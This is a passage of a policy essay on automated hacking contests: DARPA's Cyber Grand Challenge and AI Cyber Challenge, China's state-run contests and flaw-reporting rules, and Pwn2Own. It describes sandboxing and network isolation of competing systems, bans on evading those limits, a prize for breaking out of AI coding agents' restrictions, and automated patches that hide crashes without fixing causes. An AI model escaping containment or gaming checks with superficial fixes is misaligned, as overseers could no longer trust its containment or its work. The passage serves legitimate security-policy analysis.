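The containment was probably stronger because it also kept the competition fair. Entrants wanted proof that their rivals weren't cheating, and DARPA wanted results that would withstand scrutiny, so both had reasons to accept expensive controls even if they thought an escape unlikely. A sponsor can't count on the same support for a rule that protects only people outside the competition.

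The containment did much less to protect the entrants from one another. One team's attacks went into an endless loop after scoring, which tied up the target's processor and could slow its other programs. Several teams hid back doors in their repaired programs in case a rival copied them, though no machine put one of these programs into use. Another team planted an easily found flaw that could not be triggered on the contest hardware, and several rivals wasted attacks on it. When a team complained that files from rivals could disrupt its analysis software, DARPA declined to add any protection. These tricks were harmless in a closed game, but outside one, an automatic defender has to handle hostile files, and a machine that installs a stranger's repair may be letting an attacker in.

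### What teams could keep and what DARPA published

DARPA claimed no rights to software that open-track teams developed. It took government purpose rights to the proposal-track work it funded, which let the government use the results for its own purposes. The rules required technical papers from the finalists, but DARPA planned to share these only within the government and with a few support contractors under nondisclosure agreements. It had published the equivalent papers after the first two vehicle races. The logs of the final, including network traffic and repaired programs, went into the public domain.

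As a result, attacks that worked only on DECREE were published, while DARPA kept the descriptions of how machines had found them. The reason seems to have been commercial, although withholding the descriptions would also make sense as a safety measure. In the same passage, DARPA promised not to give the papers to contractors who might copy or sell the work. The promise did not restrict the teams. Shellphish released Mechanical Phish as open source, in more than 30 code repositories, and described it in the hacker magazine Phrack. Auto (2017) called that description the best technical account of a top system. Within a year, researchers had used the code to build a version that could ask people for help, described in *Rise of the HaCRS* (2017).

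DARPA's releases also helped the field grow. Researchers who analyze compiled software had lacked a common set of test programs, according to the *Survey of Automated Vulnerability Detection and Exploit Generation Techniques* (2017), and the contest gave them one. MIT Lincoln Laboratory's *Cyber Grand Challenge* archive still offers the programs, submissions, scores and software tools to anyone who wants to do research or hold a similar event. China soon held contests modeled on DARPA's.

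### What the machines achieved

The final ran for a little over nine hours according to MIT Lincoln Laboratory, but nearly twelve according to *CGC*, DARPA's summary of the program. Machines broke into 20 challenge sets, at least five of them through flaws that the challenge authors had not intended, according to *DARPA CGC Recap*, a message by Eagle (2017), one of the organizers. Thompson examined every successful attack and found, in *Reverse Engineering in Reverse*, that half did not work as the challenge authors had intended. The two figures are compatible because Eagle counted programs and Thompson counted attacks.

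These accidental discoveries matter more outside the contest than the overall success rate does. Unlike the planted flaws, which were known in advance, they were ordinary programming mistakes that the programmer had missed, which is what attackers look for in real software.

But most of the flaws that the machines exploited were simple. Eagle described the majority as stack overflows, a long-familiar mistake in which a program writes more data into part of its memory than will fit there. He counted only one legitimate attack on the heap, a different area of memory that is often harder to exploit. The machines missed most of the challenge sets.

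Their repairs were less precise than their attacks. Thompson and Vidas found that the machines added general protections that made flaws harder to exploit, rather than really fixing the underlying mistakes. DARPA had tried to discourage this by penalizing programs that became slower or larger. But many contest programs were so small that even a modest repair would have incurred a heavy penalty, so the organizers padded each one with an unneeded document and a pointless calculation. Teams could delete the padding and use the freed space and running time for general protections. Such protections can still keep an attacker out, and the machines worked quickly. According to lecture slides from the summer school ISSISP (2017), they found and patched well-known critical flaws, including Heartbleed, in under five minutes.

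Mayhem's win is weaker evidence of skill than it looks. Zurier (2016), in *Team With Carnegie Mellon Roots Wins Machine Hacking Contest*, reported that the machine led for most of the contest but crashed more than halfway through. The blogger fuzyll (2016), in *The Only Winning Move*, found from the raw data that Mayhem did nothing for about the last 30 rounds because data was taking too long to reach it. It still finished first because earlier submissions stayed in play without being resent, and a program that nobody broke into kept earning 2 points a round. Mayhem also lost no points to unnecessary repairs while it was doing nothing.

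### Mayhem against human teams

The organizers of DEF CON's own capture-the-flag contest invited Mayhem to play against people, beginning the day after the final. Mayhem was the first machine to take part. To make this possible, the organizers ran all the programs on DECREE and based the rules on the Cyber Grand Challenge format, as LegitBS (2016) had announced in June, so the human teams competed in a format designed for machines.

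Mayhem finished last of 15 teams with 72,047 points, less than 2 percent behind the team in 14th place. The winners, PPP, had 113,555. LegitBS noted that Mayhem had moved ahead of human teams many times during the contest. The scores probably understate the gap between Mayhem and PPP, because under this kind of scoring even an idle team earns points for programs that keep working and aren't exploited.

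The result was still somewhat better than DARPA had led people to expect. A year earlier, Walker had predicted in *Machine vs. Machine* that the first systems would not be able to compete meaningfully against experts or defend working networks. The machine could sometimes overtake an elite team, which came close to disproving the first part of that prediction. The result didn't test the second part, because DECREE wasn't a working network.

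### From the contest to companies and the military

Two of the three winning systems came from companies that already worked on software security. GrammaTech sold tools for checking software before the contest. ForAllSecure grew out of more than a decade of research at Carnegie Mellon University, Zurier reported, and it used the publicity and the $2 million to develop Mayhem into a product for testing software. Its chief executive described the company's mission as making the world's software safe by automatically finding and repairing exploitable bugs (Brumley, 2018).

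The military had an interest in the technology from the start. DARPA funded ForAllSecure and GrammaTech, among other teams, so the government could use the technology it had paid for without buying the finished product. Walker expected the Pentagon to benefit mainly as a user of commercial software, which would become easier for everyone to defend. Others in the military saw wider uses. The Defense Department's article on the final described an Army program that hoped to use similar capabilities in a system combining cyber and electronic warfare. The Defense Department later became a Mayhem customer.

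DARPA commissioned a simulation of every computer in the contest to keep hackers under control, but the simulation also turned out to be useful for finding flaws. Once it was running, the CGC Monitor's builders added a way to run a program backwards from a successful attack and locate the mistake behind it. *Full Software System Simulations Can Reveal Cyberattack Vulnerabilities*, a page by the software company Wind River, describes RESim, a tool that also began in the contest and runs on the same simulator. People use RESim to look for vulnerabilities in the software inside real devices. As a vendor, Wind River has reason to exaggerate how essential the tool is, but the change from containing hackers to finding flaws is clear.

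### Whether the containment limited later uses

The containment protected the event very well. There is no sign that any attack escaped, and several independent layers would have had to fail before one could. Even then, there was almost nothing on the internet that an attack could have run on or broken into.

The same measures did little to limit what the methods could do later, because a system that could reason about DECREE programs already had much of what it needed to analyze ordinary ones. DECREE differed from ordinary systems mainly in how programs communicated with the operating system. Otherwise, the contest was deliberately realistic. The programs used standard 32-bit Intel instructions and were written in C and related languages, and their flaws came from a public catalog of mistakes in real software. *Rise of the HaCRS* points out that even the seven system calls had close equivalents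 in Linux.

Real programs are much larger than the contest's, use hundreds of system calls and depend on files and other software. Walker said the prototypes needed a huge amount of engineering before they could guard real networks, and attackers would have had to do much of the same work. The gap between the contest and real software delayed misuse more than any of the rules did, but it would shrink as the technology improved. DARPA also wanted to close it. The scoring team's aims included prototypes that industry could readily adopt, and DARPA's successor contest, the AI Cyber Challenge, moved from what *ATLANTIS* (2025) calls a "contrived computer architecture" to real open-source software.

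The underlying techniques predated the contest. They include fuzzing, which feeds a program large numbers of unusual inputs to see what makes it fail, and symbolic execution, which works out mathematically what input would send a program down a particular path. DARPA listed both in the 2014 rules as tools that human analysts already used. The contest contributed by paying teams to combine such tools into systems that ran for hours without help, and by giving everyone else the data to try the same. Given Carnegie Mellon's long head start, someone would probably have built such a system without the contest, but there might not have been seven of them by 2016.

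To limit later misuse, DARPA would have needed use conditions or stricter release terms. The 2014 rules banned breaking the law in order to take part, but they did not limit who could later buy an entrant's system or what a buyer could do with it. They also did not require teams to separate the parts that wrote attacks from the parts that wrote repairs before releasing their code. Separating them might have achieved little, because both rely on the same analysis.

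DARPA asked for somewhat more in CHESS, a later program run through contracts that studied how people and computers could find software flaws together. DARPA's *CUI Guide Computers and Humans Exploring Software Security* (2018) required each research team to work out which export controls applied to its project and report them to the agency. Export law also applied to entrants in the Cyber Grand Challenge, but the contest rules did not require them to tell DARPA how it applied to their work.

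## Chinese state-backed hacking contests since 2017

In September 2017, 13 months after the final of DARPA's Cyber Grand Challenge, China held its own contest for machines that find, exploit and repair software flaws. More followed under the name Robot Hacking Games. They are a test of diffusion, because Chinese officials had been watching DARPA's contest. The Tianfu Cup, which began in China in 2018, pays hackers for breaking into widely used products such as iPhones and Windows. It closely resembles Pwn2Own, a private contest, but the flaws hackers find go to the Chinese state, so it can be used to test the effect of release terms.

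### From Las Vegas to Wuhan

Much of the English-language evidence on the Robot Hacking Games comes from *Robot Hacking Games* (Cary, 2021), a CSET report that draws on Chinese sources. The security expert Bruce Schneier wrote in *AIs as Computer Hackers* that he had not known the Games existed until Cary described them.

By 2014, Chinese policy journals and industry magazines were stressing the importance of DARPA's contest. That year President Xi Jinping called for China to become a "cyber powerhouse," and officials then had to work out which technologies this required.

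One of them was Xu Guibao, a senior manager at a think tank under China's industry ministry and the lead author of a 2015 national plan for AI. In 2017 Xu published an article on what China should learn from American work on automated attack and defense. Xu compared Mayhem's performance against human hackers to the 2016 victory of DeepMind's AlphaGo over the Go champion Lee Sedol, although Mayhem had finished last. Xu urged China to speed up its work on "robots", meaning cyber reasoning systems, that could repair, attack and defend networks by themselves.

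Cary argues that the government took this advice, but the earliest evidence is weak. A national AI plan from 2017 called for more research on AI and cybersecurity, which is a very broad category. The plan for 2018 to 2020 was more specific and listed finding software flaws among the problems companies should use AI to solve.

The organizers of the first Games, in Wuhan, copied DARPA's event down to the colored lights and team logos on the server racks. The Ministry of State Security, China's main civilian intelligence agency, supervised the contest through its 13th Bureau. The education ministry and the national internet regulator were also supervisors. The 22 teams included one each from the United States, Russia and Ukraine. The winner, Halfbit, came from the National University of Defense Technology, a military academy.

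Cary writes that Halfbit beat a finalist from DARPA's contest, but the endnotes make this less certain. The American team came from the University of California, Riverside, and competed under a name that no DARPA entrant had used. Cary inferred the team's connection to DARPA's contest from the résumé of a professor who probably led the team.

The evidence is even weaker for the claim that a Chinese team in Wuhan entered open-source code published by a DARPA entrant. If true, this would be the most direct known case of technology spreading from one contest to the other, though the copied code did not win. Cary's only source is an interview with an unnamed person, and the report identifies neither the team nor the code. The claim is plausible because one DARPA entrant, Shellphish, had put its whole system online.

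Acquisition was another possible route besides publication. According to the headline of a November 2017 CyberScoop story cited in the same endnote, Huawei, the Chinese technology company, had tried to acquire technology from the winners of DARPA's contest.

### The move to military hosts

The 13th Bureau and the education ministry oversaw the first three Games. In 2019 the internet regulator and a university of the People's Liberation Army (PLA), China's military, oversaw the Qiangwang Cup. The university belonged to the part of the PLA responsible for hacking operations. A little-known laboratory hosted the 2021 Zongheng Cup. Cary traced the laboratory to the PLA's weapons development department through its researchers' other affiliations. Each team in that contest consisted of two people and an automated system.

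These hosts were well placed to recruit students and identify useful tools. The 13th Bureau's motives are harder to determine, because it handles ordinary security for government agencies and also has links to hacking operations.

One company, Integrity Tech, ran all the Games up to 2021. *Capture the (red) flag* (Cary and Benincasa, 2024) reports that it also supplies the closed practice networks for at least 26 of China's recurring hacking contests. In September 2024 the FBI announced that it had seized a network of hijacked devices that Integrity Tech controlled, and linked the network to a hacking group with ties to the Chinese government. The network had affected more than 260,000 devices by that June.

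The operator of a closed network can record how every entrant attacks and defends, which complicates the case for containment conditions. Cary and Benincasa think these records probably made Integrity Tech better at real operations, though they could not tell by how much.

Prize money seems to have had little effect on turnout. Winners of the Games received about $50,000, compared with about $250,000 at private contests, and Cary attributes the strong turnout to political pressure on universities and companies. The Games are therefore poor evidence about what a larger prize would achieve.

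### What the Games show about a contest as a signal

DARPA's contest clearly caught a rival government's attention and gave it a format to copy. DARPA's containment could not have prevented this, because the public demonstration showed that machines could do the work.

It is much less clear that China got the capability sooner as a result. Cary writes that Xu was also impressed by AlphaGo's victory and by WannaCry, malicious software that spread around the world in spring 2017 and hit many Chinese networks. China also already had excellent hackers. A team from Tsinghua University reached the final of DEF CON's contest in 2013, and another Chinese group won at Pwn2Own in 2014. A military academy won in Wuhan soon after DARPA's final, so it probably had some relevant expertise already.

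Little public evidence exists about how the Chinese systems worked or how good they were. Cary reported that neither DARPA's entrants nor the Chinese ones used machine learning. Schneier relied on Cary's report for the history but was certain that most of the Chinese entrants were using machine learning by 2022. He gave no evidence for this. Cary expected Chinese state hackers to adopt tools from the Games but cited no case of their doing so. In 2021, Cary judged that nobody had yet built a complete system for finding, exploiting and repairing flaws.

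China persisted with the format for longer than the United States. It held at least seven of these contests by 2021, while DARPA moved its research into separate programs and did not start another large contest in the field until 2023. Cary concluded that the United States might need to invest more, and suggested public contests with prizes big enough to turn winners into businesses. An American contest had inspired the Chinese ones, which Cary then cited in arguing for more American ones. A sponsor that considers only what its own entrants might do with their systems will miss the risk that its contest leads other countries to hold rival ones.

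### China's rules on contests and software flaws

Pwn2Own, which began in 2007, pays hackers who break into popular products using flaws that the makers don't know about. The Zero Day Initiative, part of the security company Trend Micro, runs the contest and passes the flaws to the makers. Chinese companies won the overall title at every event from 2016, when that title was introduced, until they stopped taking part, contest organizer Dustin Childs said in an article carried by Insurance Journal (2025).

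In 2017 Zhou Hongyi, founder of the Chinese security company Qihoo 360, criticized Chinese teams that competed abroad. He argued that a software flaw is no longer useful once it becomes public, and that both the researchers and their knowledge should "stay in China," as Threatpost reported. No Chinese team competed at Pwn2Own in 2018.

A government notice put the new approach in writing in June 2018. According to Cary and Benincasa, it required hackers to apply to the Ministry of Public Security, the national police, before traveling to a foreign contest. Some accounts, including The Conversation's *A Chinese hacking competition may have given Beijing new ways to spy*, instead describe the policy as a ban on competing abroad. The notice also required that flaws found at contests be reported to the police and "other relevant departments," and it prohibited large prizes, a limit the Tianfu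 Cup ignored.

In 2021 China adopted a broader rule on software flaws, including those found outside contests. Accounts of it differ. Insurance Journal says it requires flaws to be reported to the industry ministry within 48 hours and limits telling anyone else first. Cary and Benincasa read it as requiring researchers to tell only the vendor until a patch is out, though they note that some report to the ministry anyway out of fear. China's foreign ministry told Bloomberg that the rules support reporting flaws directly to vendors, including foreign ones.

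The accounts are consistent if the 48-hour duty falls mainly on vendors. A researcher could then obey the rule by telling only the vendor, and the ministry would still learn of the flaw long before most users had a patch. The 2018 notice matters more for contests because under it flaws go directly to the police. It was also the rule in force at the first Tianfu Cup.

Entrants in the Zhujian Cup, a student contest at a Chinese university in December 2023, had to promise to keep the flaws they found secret, to delete any data they took and any back doors they installed, and not to damage the target systems. An ordinary contest network has no real data to delete, so Cary and Benincasa suspect that the students were attacking a real intelligence target, though they acknowledge that they have no conclusive proof. If they are right, the rules resembled safety conditions but served mainly to keep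 the operation from being discovered.

### The iPhone exploit of 2018

At the first Tianfu Cup, in November 2018, the researcher Qixun Zhao won $200,000 for an exploit, which is code that uses one or more flaws to break into a system. The exploit, called Chaos, could remotely take over even the latest iPhones. Apple released a fix in January 2019. In the two months before the fix, the Chinese government used Chaos to spy on Uyghurs, a mostly Muslim minority in China, according to MIT Technology Review's *How China turned a prize-winning iPhone hack against the Uyghurs* (2021).

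There is good evidence that someone used the exploit before it was fixed. Zhao suggested that the attacks came after the fix, but Threatpost noted that both Google and Apple had documented earlier use. The evidence on how the attackers got the exploit is much weaker. Zhao denied involvement and could not remember who had received the code after the contest. The police may have passed it on after receiving it under the 2018 notice, but the attackers could also have got it from the organizers or someone close to the team.

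A later leak makes the official route more plausible. Files from i-Soon, a Chinese hacking contractor, include a chat in which employees discussed a request to the Ministry of Public Security for flaws from the Tianfu Cup. Winnona DeSombre Bernsen, who studied the files for the Atlantic Council, a US think tank, called the contest a "likely vulnerability feeder system" for the ministry. In March 2025 US authorities charged several i-Soon employees with hacking for Chinese intelligence agencies. China denies the hacking allegations. The chat shows that a contractor expected the ministry to have the flaws, but it does not show that Chaos reached the attackers this way.

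The attackers may also have had other ways into iPhones. Google found hacked websites that infected any vulnerable iPhone used to visit them. Apple patched the flaws behind these sites on February 7, 2019 (Schneier, *Massive iPhone Hack Targets Uyghurs*), after it had fixed Chaos. So the contest probably added to a surveillance campaign that had other tools, and some victims might have been hacked without the contest.

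### From discovery to patch

To win at the October 2026 Pwn2Own contest in Cork, Ireland, an entrant whose attack succeeds must immediately give the organizers a working exploit and a detailed written explanation. The Zero Day Initiative's rules disqualify an entrant who leaves out the explanation. The organizers pay within eight weeks after a winner has met all the requirements, so they can withhold the money if the entrant doesn't cooperate.

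The organizers then give the details to the vendor, which has up to 90 days to release a patch before the organizers publish them, according to CipherWatch's *The Pwn2Own 90-Day Clock* (2026). The deadline is meant to pressure vendors that might otherwise delay. The organizers say an earlier cut in their general deadline, from 180 days to 120, led vendors to fix flaws faster (Zero Day Initiative's *New Disclosure Timelines for Bugs Resulting from Incomplete Patches*).

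| | Pwn2Own | Tianfu Cup |
|---|---|---|
| Before the contest | The entrant knows the flaw | The entrant knows the flaw |
| First recipients after a win | The organizers, then the vendor at once | The organizers, the police and other state bodies |
| When the vendor learns of it | On the day of the demonstration or soon after | Unclear |
| Deadline for a patch | Up to 90 days | None publicly known |
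| Who could exploit the flaw before the patch | The entrant, or someone at the organizer or vendor | The entrant, the organizers, state agencies and their contractors |

Apple fixed Chaos in about two months, well within the 90 days that Pwn2Own allows, so that deadline would not have protected the Uyghurs. Who had the exploit during those two months mattered more. A sponsor that adopted Pwn2Own's deadline but gave the flaws to an intelligence agency first would not prevent the same kind of attack.

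Pwn2Own's terms also leave gaps. Entrants can know about a flaw for months before the contest, and the rules provide no way to tell whether they have already sold it. Entrants must hand over an exploit only if they demonstrate it successfully. Once someone has broken into a product, the organizers normally cancel the remaining attempts on it, so other entrants may leave with working exploits that the vendor never sees. Trend Micro also benefits, because Zero Day Initiative's *Disclosure Policy* allows it to send protective filters to its own customers when it notifies the vendor, while everyone else waits for the patch.

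### What else differs between the two contests

In 2018, hackers from the same Chinese community moved from Pwn2Own, which informed vendors of flaws, to the Tianfu Cup, which informed the state. This is the closest thing to a controlled comparison, but the law, the organizers and the political pressure on hackers all changed at about the same time. Even with Pwn2Own's written rules, the Tianfu Cup would have operated under the 2018 notice, and the police could have demanded the flaws regardless of what the organizers had promised.

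The organizers' interests differ as well. Trend Micro sells security products and needs vendors to trust it. The Chinese state both protects networks and spies on people, and it was already watching Uyghurs closely. Other governments have similar conflicts. In 2016 a group called the Shadow Brokers released hacking tools allegedly stolen from the US National Security Agency, which had kept secret the flaws those tools exploited. But the agency does not require American researchers to hand over the flaws they find, according to Childs.

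Who received the flaws found at these contests depended more on the contest and the law that governed it than on the hackers' nationality. The Chinese teams at Pwn2Own all followed its disclosure rules, and the Tianfu Cup has had foreign entrants. In 2019, for example, a researcher from the Singapore company STAR Labs broke into Adobe's PDF reader there, according to the company's announcement, *Tianfu Cup 2019* (2019).

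Failures at either contest are also hard to count. Chaos became known because Google happened to find the hacked websites and researchers could match the code to a public demonstration. If a spy agency quietly used a flaw from Pwn2Own before it was patched, outsiders might never connect the two. The count of confirmed cases, one at the Tianfu Cup and none at Pwn2Own, is therefore weaker evidence than the difference in their rules, since the Tianfu Cup's rules gave the Chinese state early access by design.

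GeekPwn, a private hacking contest in China, stopped after 2021 and reopened in Singapore in 2023 as GeekCon. Cary and Benincasa think the contest may have moved to escape the state's new rule on reporting flaws. They don't know whether GeekCon reports the flaws found there to the ministry, and its organizers did not reply to their questions.

### The contests in 2026

The Tianfu Cup has become more secretive. It paid out $1.9 million in 2021, paused in 2022, returned in 2023 with a focus on Chinese products and then stopped for two years. The Ministry of Public Security organized the next contest, on January 29 and 30, 2026, according to Briefly's *China Revives Tianfu Cup Hacking Contest Under Increased Secrecy*, a summary of a SecurityWeek report. The organizers blocked foreign visitors from the website and removed public material about the event, but researchers had already saved the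 list of targets. VPNCentral's *China Relaunches Tianfu Cup Hacking Contest with Government Control and Secrecy* puts the total prize money at 1 million yuan, about $140,000, and reports that the targets included the iPhone 17, Windows 11 and software for running AI models.

The 2026 event also had a track for AI agents that hunt for flaws, which brought the Tianfu Cup closer to the Robot Hacking Games. The overall winner was 360, the company Zhou founded. It credited a system of cooperating AI agents with about half the flaws it found at the contest, and claimed the system had found nearly 1,000 in total (SecurityWeek's *Chinese Cybersecurity Firm's AI Hacking Claims Draw Comparisons to Claude Mythos*). These included a critical flaw in Microsoft Office that had reportedly gone unnoticed for eight years. But 360 also claimed a Windows flaw that Microsoft credits to researchers from Taiwan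 and South Korea. Eugenio Benincasa, who studies Chinese hacking at ETH Zurich, judged that the system speeds up separate stages of the work and does not match Claude Mythos, the Anthropic model that found thousands of flaws.

In June 2026 the company unveiled two AI models, one for finding flaws and one for automated defense. According to *Chinese cybersecurity company 360 unveils "China's version of Mythos"* (ChinaTechNews.com, 2026), Zhou called the first the "Chinese Mythos" and said it had found 3,432 flaws, of which the government had confirmed 105. He admitted that it was 20 to 30 percent behind American models. The low number of confirmations may only mean that checking takes time. Still, the state has seen at least some of the company's discoveries. A contest that once collected a few exploits from human experts could collect many more from systems like these, and the state would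 have access to them before vendors had patched the products.

Pwn2Own now includes AI products among its targets. Its October 2026 rules offered $40,000 for breaking out of the restrictions on either Anthropic's Claude Code or OpenAI's Codex, both AI coding agents, and up to $300,000 for a remote attack on an iPhone.

China's contests for automated systems have reopened to foreign teams, at least in Hong Kong. The first AI x Cybersecurity Challenge there drew 290 teams from Hong Kong, mainland China and overseas, according to Guangzhou Daily's *Final round of inaugural "AI x Cybersecurity Challenge" held* (2026). In the August 23 final, 40 teams ran AI agents they had designed in a simulated network, according to Qianlong's *首届“人工智能网络安全挑战赛”决赛在中国香港举行* (2026). The organizers, including Hong Kong's Digital Policy Office and the Chinese Academy of Cyberspace Studies, presented it as a defensive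 contest, although the agents had to find flaws to win.

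## The AI Cyber Challenge, 2023 to 2025

In August 2023, seven years after the Cyber Grand Challenge final, DARPA announced a second contest for machines that find and repair software flaws. It ran the AI Cyber Challenge with ARPA-H, a government agency that funds health research. Entrants could now use large language models, the technology behind chatbots, and they worked on real open-source programs, whose code anyone can read and reuse. The attacks in the 2016 contest worked only on DECREE, but a flaw in one of these programs could expose computers all over the world. DARPA also required every finalist to publish its system, which made it available to attackers as well as defenders.

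### From 42 teams to seven

DARPA's *Artificial Intelligence Cyber Challenge (AIxCC) Rules* (2024) offered $29.5 million in prizes. Up to seven small businesses could win $1 million each for a written plan, which was more like a grant than a prize for a demonstrated result. The top seven teams in the semifinal would get $2 million each, and the top three in the final would get $4 million, $3 million and $1.5 million. Each team needed at least one US citizen or permanent resident, but its other members could have any nationality. Team Atlanta, which won the final, included researchers from Georgia Tech, Samsung Research and two South Korean universities.

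Forty-two teams competed for places in the final. In the August 2024 semifinal, their systems worked on altered copies of five programs, including the Linux kernel and the SQLite database. They found 22 of the flaws the organizers had planted and patched 15, according to DARPA (2024).

The scored round of the final opened on June 26, 2025, and lasted about 143 hours, during which nobody could touch the systems. Each of the seven teams had $85,000 for cloud computing and $50,000 for commercial language models. The most thorough account of the round is *SoK* (Zhang, Park and colleagues, 2026), whose authors include finalists and organizers. *SoK* counts 53 tasks, 48 of which affected the score. Systems had 12 hours for tasks that involved searching an entire program and six hours for those that involved checking a proposed change to one.

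The organizers planted most of the flaws by hand in private copies of the programs. They based the flaws on past mistakes but made them new, so that no language model could have memorized the answers. To prove a flaw existed, a system had to supply input that reliably made the program crash, a weaker proof than the 2016 final had required. Turning a crash into a break-in can be very hard or impossible, so requiring only a crash gave entrants less reason to build complete attacks.

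### How two of the systems worked

Team Atlanta's system, Atlantis, ran many independent methods at once so that one might succeed where others failed. Some of its machines ran fuzzers, which try unusual inputs on a program, and shared the most promising inputs with each other. When the fuzzers could get no further into the program, a language model read the code and wrote a short script to produce input in the right format. Random changes almost never produce a valid PDF or spreadsheet, for example, but a model can work out the format from the code that reads the file.

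Atlantis also used language models to look for flaws directly. AI agents picked suspicious places in the code, tried to write input that would reach them, and then tried to make the program crash there. The fuzzers used even failed attempts as starting points. Once the system had a proof, it could use eight patching agents. It rebuilt the program with each proposed patch, checked that the proof no longer caused a crash, ran the project's own tests, and stopped at the first patch that passed.

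Trail of Bits, the security company that had entered the 2015 qualifying event, took second place with Buttercup. Its engineers divided the work into fixed steps and used language models only where ordinary tools could not do the job. One agent looked for the cause of a crash and another wrote the patch, while others fetched relevant code and reviewed failed attempts. The company avoided the most expensive models because it believed cheaper ones could handle small, well-defined problems. Buttercup found 28 flaws and patched 19 for about $40,000, according to Trail of Bits' *DEFCON AIxCC Stage Talk*.

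### How the score favored repair

DARPA's *AIxCC Final Competition Procedures and Scoring Guide* (2025) set a maximum of 2 points for a proof of vulnerability and 6 for a patch. The value of both fell steadily to half by the deadline:

points = maximum × (0.5 + time left ÷ (2 × time allowed))

A system could earn more with a bundle, which linked findings about the same flaw. Correctly linking a proof to a patch added half their combined value, and a wrong link subtracted the same amount. The organizers also sent 13 warnings about possible flaws, five of them false. A system earned up to 1 point for judging a warning correctly and up to 3 for linking the warning to the system's own proof and patch. Zhang and colleagues put the range for a bundle at minus 7 to plus 7 points, although DARPA's formula seems to limit the loss to 4.

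Finally, DARPA multiplied the total for each task by 1 − (1 − r)⁴, where r was the share of accurate submissions.

Suppose a system has 12 hours for a task and proves that a flaw exists after three. The proof is worth 2 × (0.5 + 9/24) = 1.75 points. Three hours later the system submits a working patch, worth 6 × (0.5 + 6/24) = 4.5 points, and links it to the proof. The link adds half of the combined 6.25 points, or about 3.13. The total is 9.38 points, more than five times the value of the proof alone.

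If the patch doesn't stop the crash, it earns no points, and the false link loses half of 1.75 points. Because only one of the three submissions was accurate, the multiplier falls to 1 − (2/3)⁴, or about 0.80.

| Submissions | Proof | Patch | Link | Multiplier | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proof only | 1.75 | none | none | 1 | 1.75 |
| Proof and working patch, linked | 1.75 | 4.5 | +3.13 | 1 | 9.38 |
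| Proof and failed patch, linked | 1.75 | 0 | −0.88 | 0.80 | 0.70 |

This corrected the main fault of the 2016 scoring, which had discouraged early repairs. DARPA also made it harder to earn points with a superficial patch. According to Trail of Bits' *Kicking off AIxCC's Finals with Buttercup* (2025), a patch had to stop every crashing input that any team had found for the same flaw, which pushed teams to fix the underlying mistake. The rules also banned unrealistic fixes that only hid a problem.

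The weights appear to have affected the final standings. The team 42-b3yond-6ug earned the second-highest score for proofs but finished sixth because a bug in its software kept most of its patches from scoring. Theori, a company with staff in the United States and South Korea, finished third, but without the accuracy penalty it would have come second and won $1.5 million more.

However, the score was limited as a safety condition, because a team usually had to build a good flaw finder to earn points for repair, and anyone who later obtained the system could use the flaw finder alone. Only three of the seven systems tried to patch flaws they had not proved, and they did so cautiously.

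The accuracy penalty was also mild. A system that was wrong half the time lost only about 6 percent of its points, because the organizers wanted to let teams experiment. In ordinary use, a volunteer maintainer would have to read all those wrong submissions.

A patch could pass every automatic test and still be bad. Zhang and colleagues gave two simpler repair agents proofs of the planted flaws and had people review the patches that passed. The reviewers rejected 38 percent of one agent's patches and 46 percent of the other's. Some patches hid the crash without fixing its cause, and others changed what the program did. The finalists mostly had lower rates of such errors, but the errors are still a serious weakness in tools meant to repair software without supervision.

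### From a sandbox to the cloud

For the semifinal, the organizers ran the systems in a closed, tightly restricted computing environment. Under DARPA's *AIxCC Semifinal Competition (ASC) Procedures and Scoring Guide* (2024), a system could use only approved commercial models and had to send every request through the organizers' proxy. DARPA banned custom models partly to find out what commercial ones could do and partly to give all teams equal computing resources.

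With only seven teams left to manage, DARPA loosened these limits for the final. Teams set up their own systems on Microsoft's Azure cloud. They could also use models they had trained themselves if the organizers approved the models at least a week ahead and could reproduce them.

During the scored round, each system still ran on an isolated network and could reach only the contest's servers, approved commercial models and whatever it needed to build and run the programs. DARPA cut off the teams' own access when the round opened and could disqualify a team whose system tried to get around the network limits.

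The change probably added little danger during the event, since the planted flaws did not exist in the public versions of the programs. Real flaws were an exception, because a system had to send code to a commercial model to analyze it, and details of a real, unpatched flaw could reach an AI company's computers. DARPA could not have used an air gap like the one in 2016 without giving up outside models. It therefore had to rely on disclosure for some of the protection that DECREE had provided in the first contest.

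### How many flaws the systems found

DARPA first announced that the systems had found 77 percent of 70 planted flaws and patched 61 percent, as CyberScoop reported. It later realized that there had been only 63 planted flaws. The systems had found 54 and patched 43, so DARPA's *AI Cyber Challenge marks pivotal inflection point for cyber defense* (2025) gives the rates as 86 and 68 percent. The 68 percent is the share of all planted flaws that were patched, although the announcement describes it as a share of the flaws found, which would be 80 percent.

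The corresponding rates in the semifinal were 37 and 25 percent. The improvement since then is hard to interpret because the organizers changed the programs and planted different flaws, the teams had another year to work, and commercial models improved.

Counts of real, previously unknown flaws differ more. DARPA announced that the systems had found 18 and patched 11. According to CyberScoop, all 11 patched flaws were in Java programs, and six of the unpatched flaws were in C programs. Zhang and colleagues later counted 25 real flaws in ten projects, of which the systems had patched 12. The specialists who checked the findings before disclosure reproduced 27 issues.

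DARPA announced its figures only six weeks after the round opened, while disclosure was still under way, so the later counts are probably more complete. The difference between 25 and 27 may come from how people grouped related crashes. None of these figures is a count of serious security holes. Many of the 25 flaws only exhausted a program's memory or made it stop, which is usually less dangerous than letting an attacker take control.

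The planted flaws were not especially hard to find. In tests under ideal conditions, Zhang and colleagues found 34 of the 63 with an ordinary fuzzer that used no language model. The finalists found 22 others, an advantage the researchers credit mostly to language models. But reliability affected the ranking as much as skill did. The systems from Trail of Bits and Theori stopped working partway through the round, while Atlantis kept scoring. Zhang and colleagues concluded that a system applying basic methods reliably would have finished in the top three.

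DARPA put the average cost at about $152 per task and compared it with bug bounties, which can pay hundreds of thousands of dollars for a reported flaw. The comparison makes the systems look cheaper than they were, because a task did not always yield a flaw and the figure leaves out two years of development. Based on Zhang and colleagues' figures, the seven systems together spent about $355,000 in the scored round, or roughly $4,500 for each distinct flaw they found, planted or real. Running a single system would have avoided some of that cost, because the seven often found the same flaws.

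### How the real flaws reached maintainers

Before the final, DARPA (2025) promised to disclose any real flaws according to the Linux Foundation's best practices. This was coordinated disclosure, unlike the practice in the Chinese contests that pass flaws to a state. Kudu Dynamics, a company that helped organize the contest, coordinated the work. The Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), part of the Linux Foundation, brought in the nonprofit Open Source Technology Improvement Fund (OSTIF), which chose the security firm Ada Logics to check the findings.

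Ada Logics reproduced each issue before anyone reported it to a project's maintainers, according to *Hack to the Future*, an account by OSTIF employee Woeste. The checks saved maintainers from sorting through false alarms, a growing problem. The maintainers of curl, a widely used program for transferring data, had ended their bug bounty because unconfirmed AI-written reports overwhelmed them. In several cases the disclosure team sent a machine-written patch with the report.

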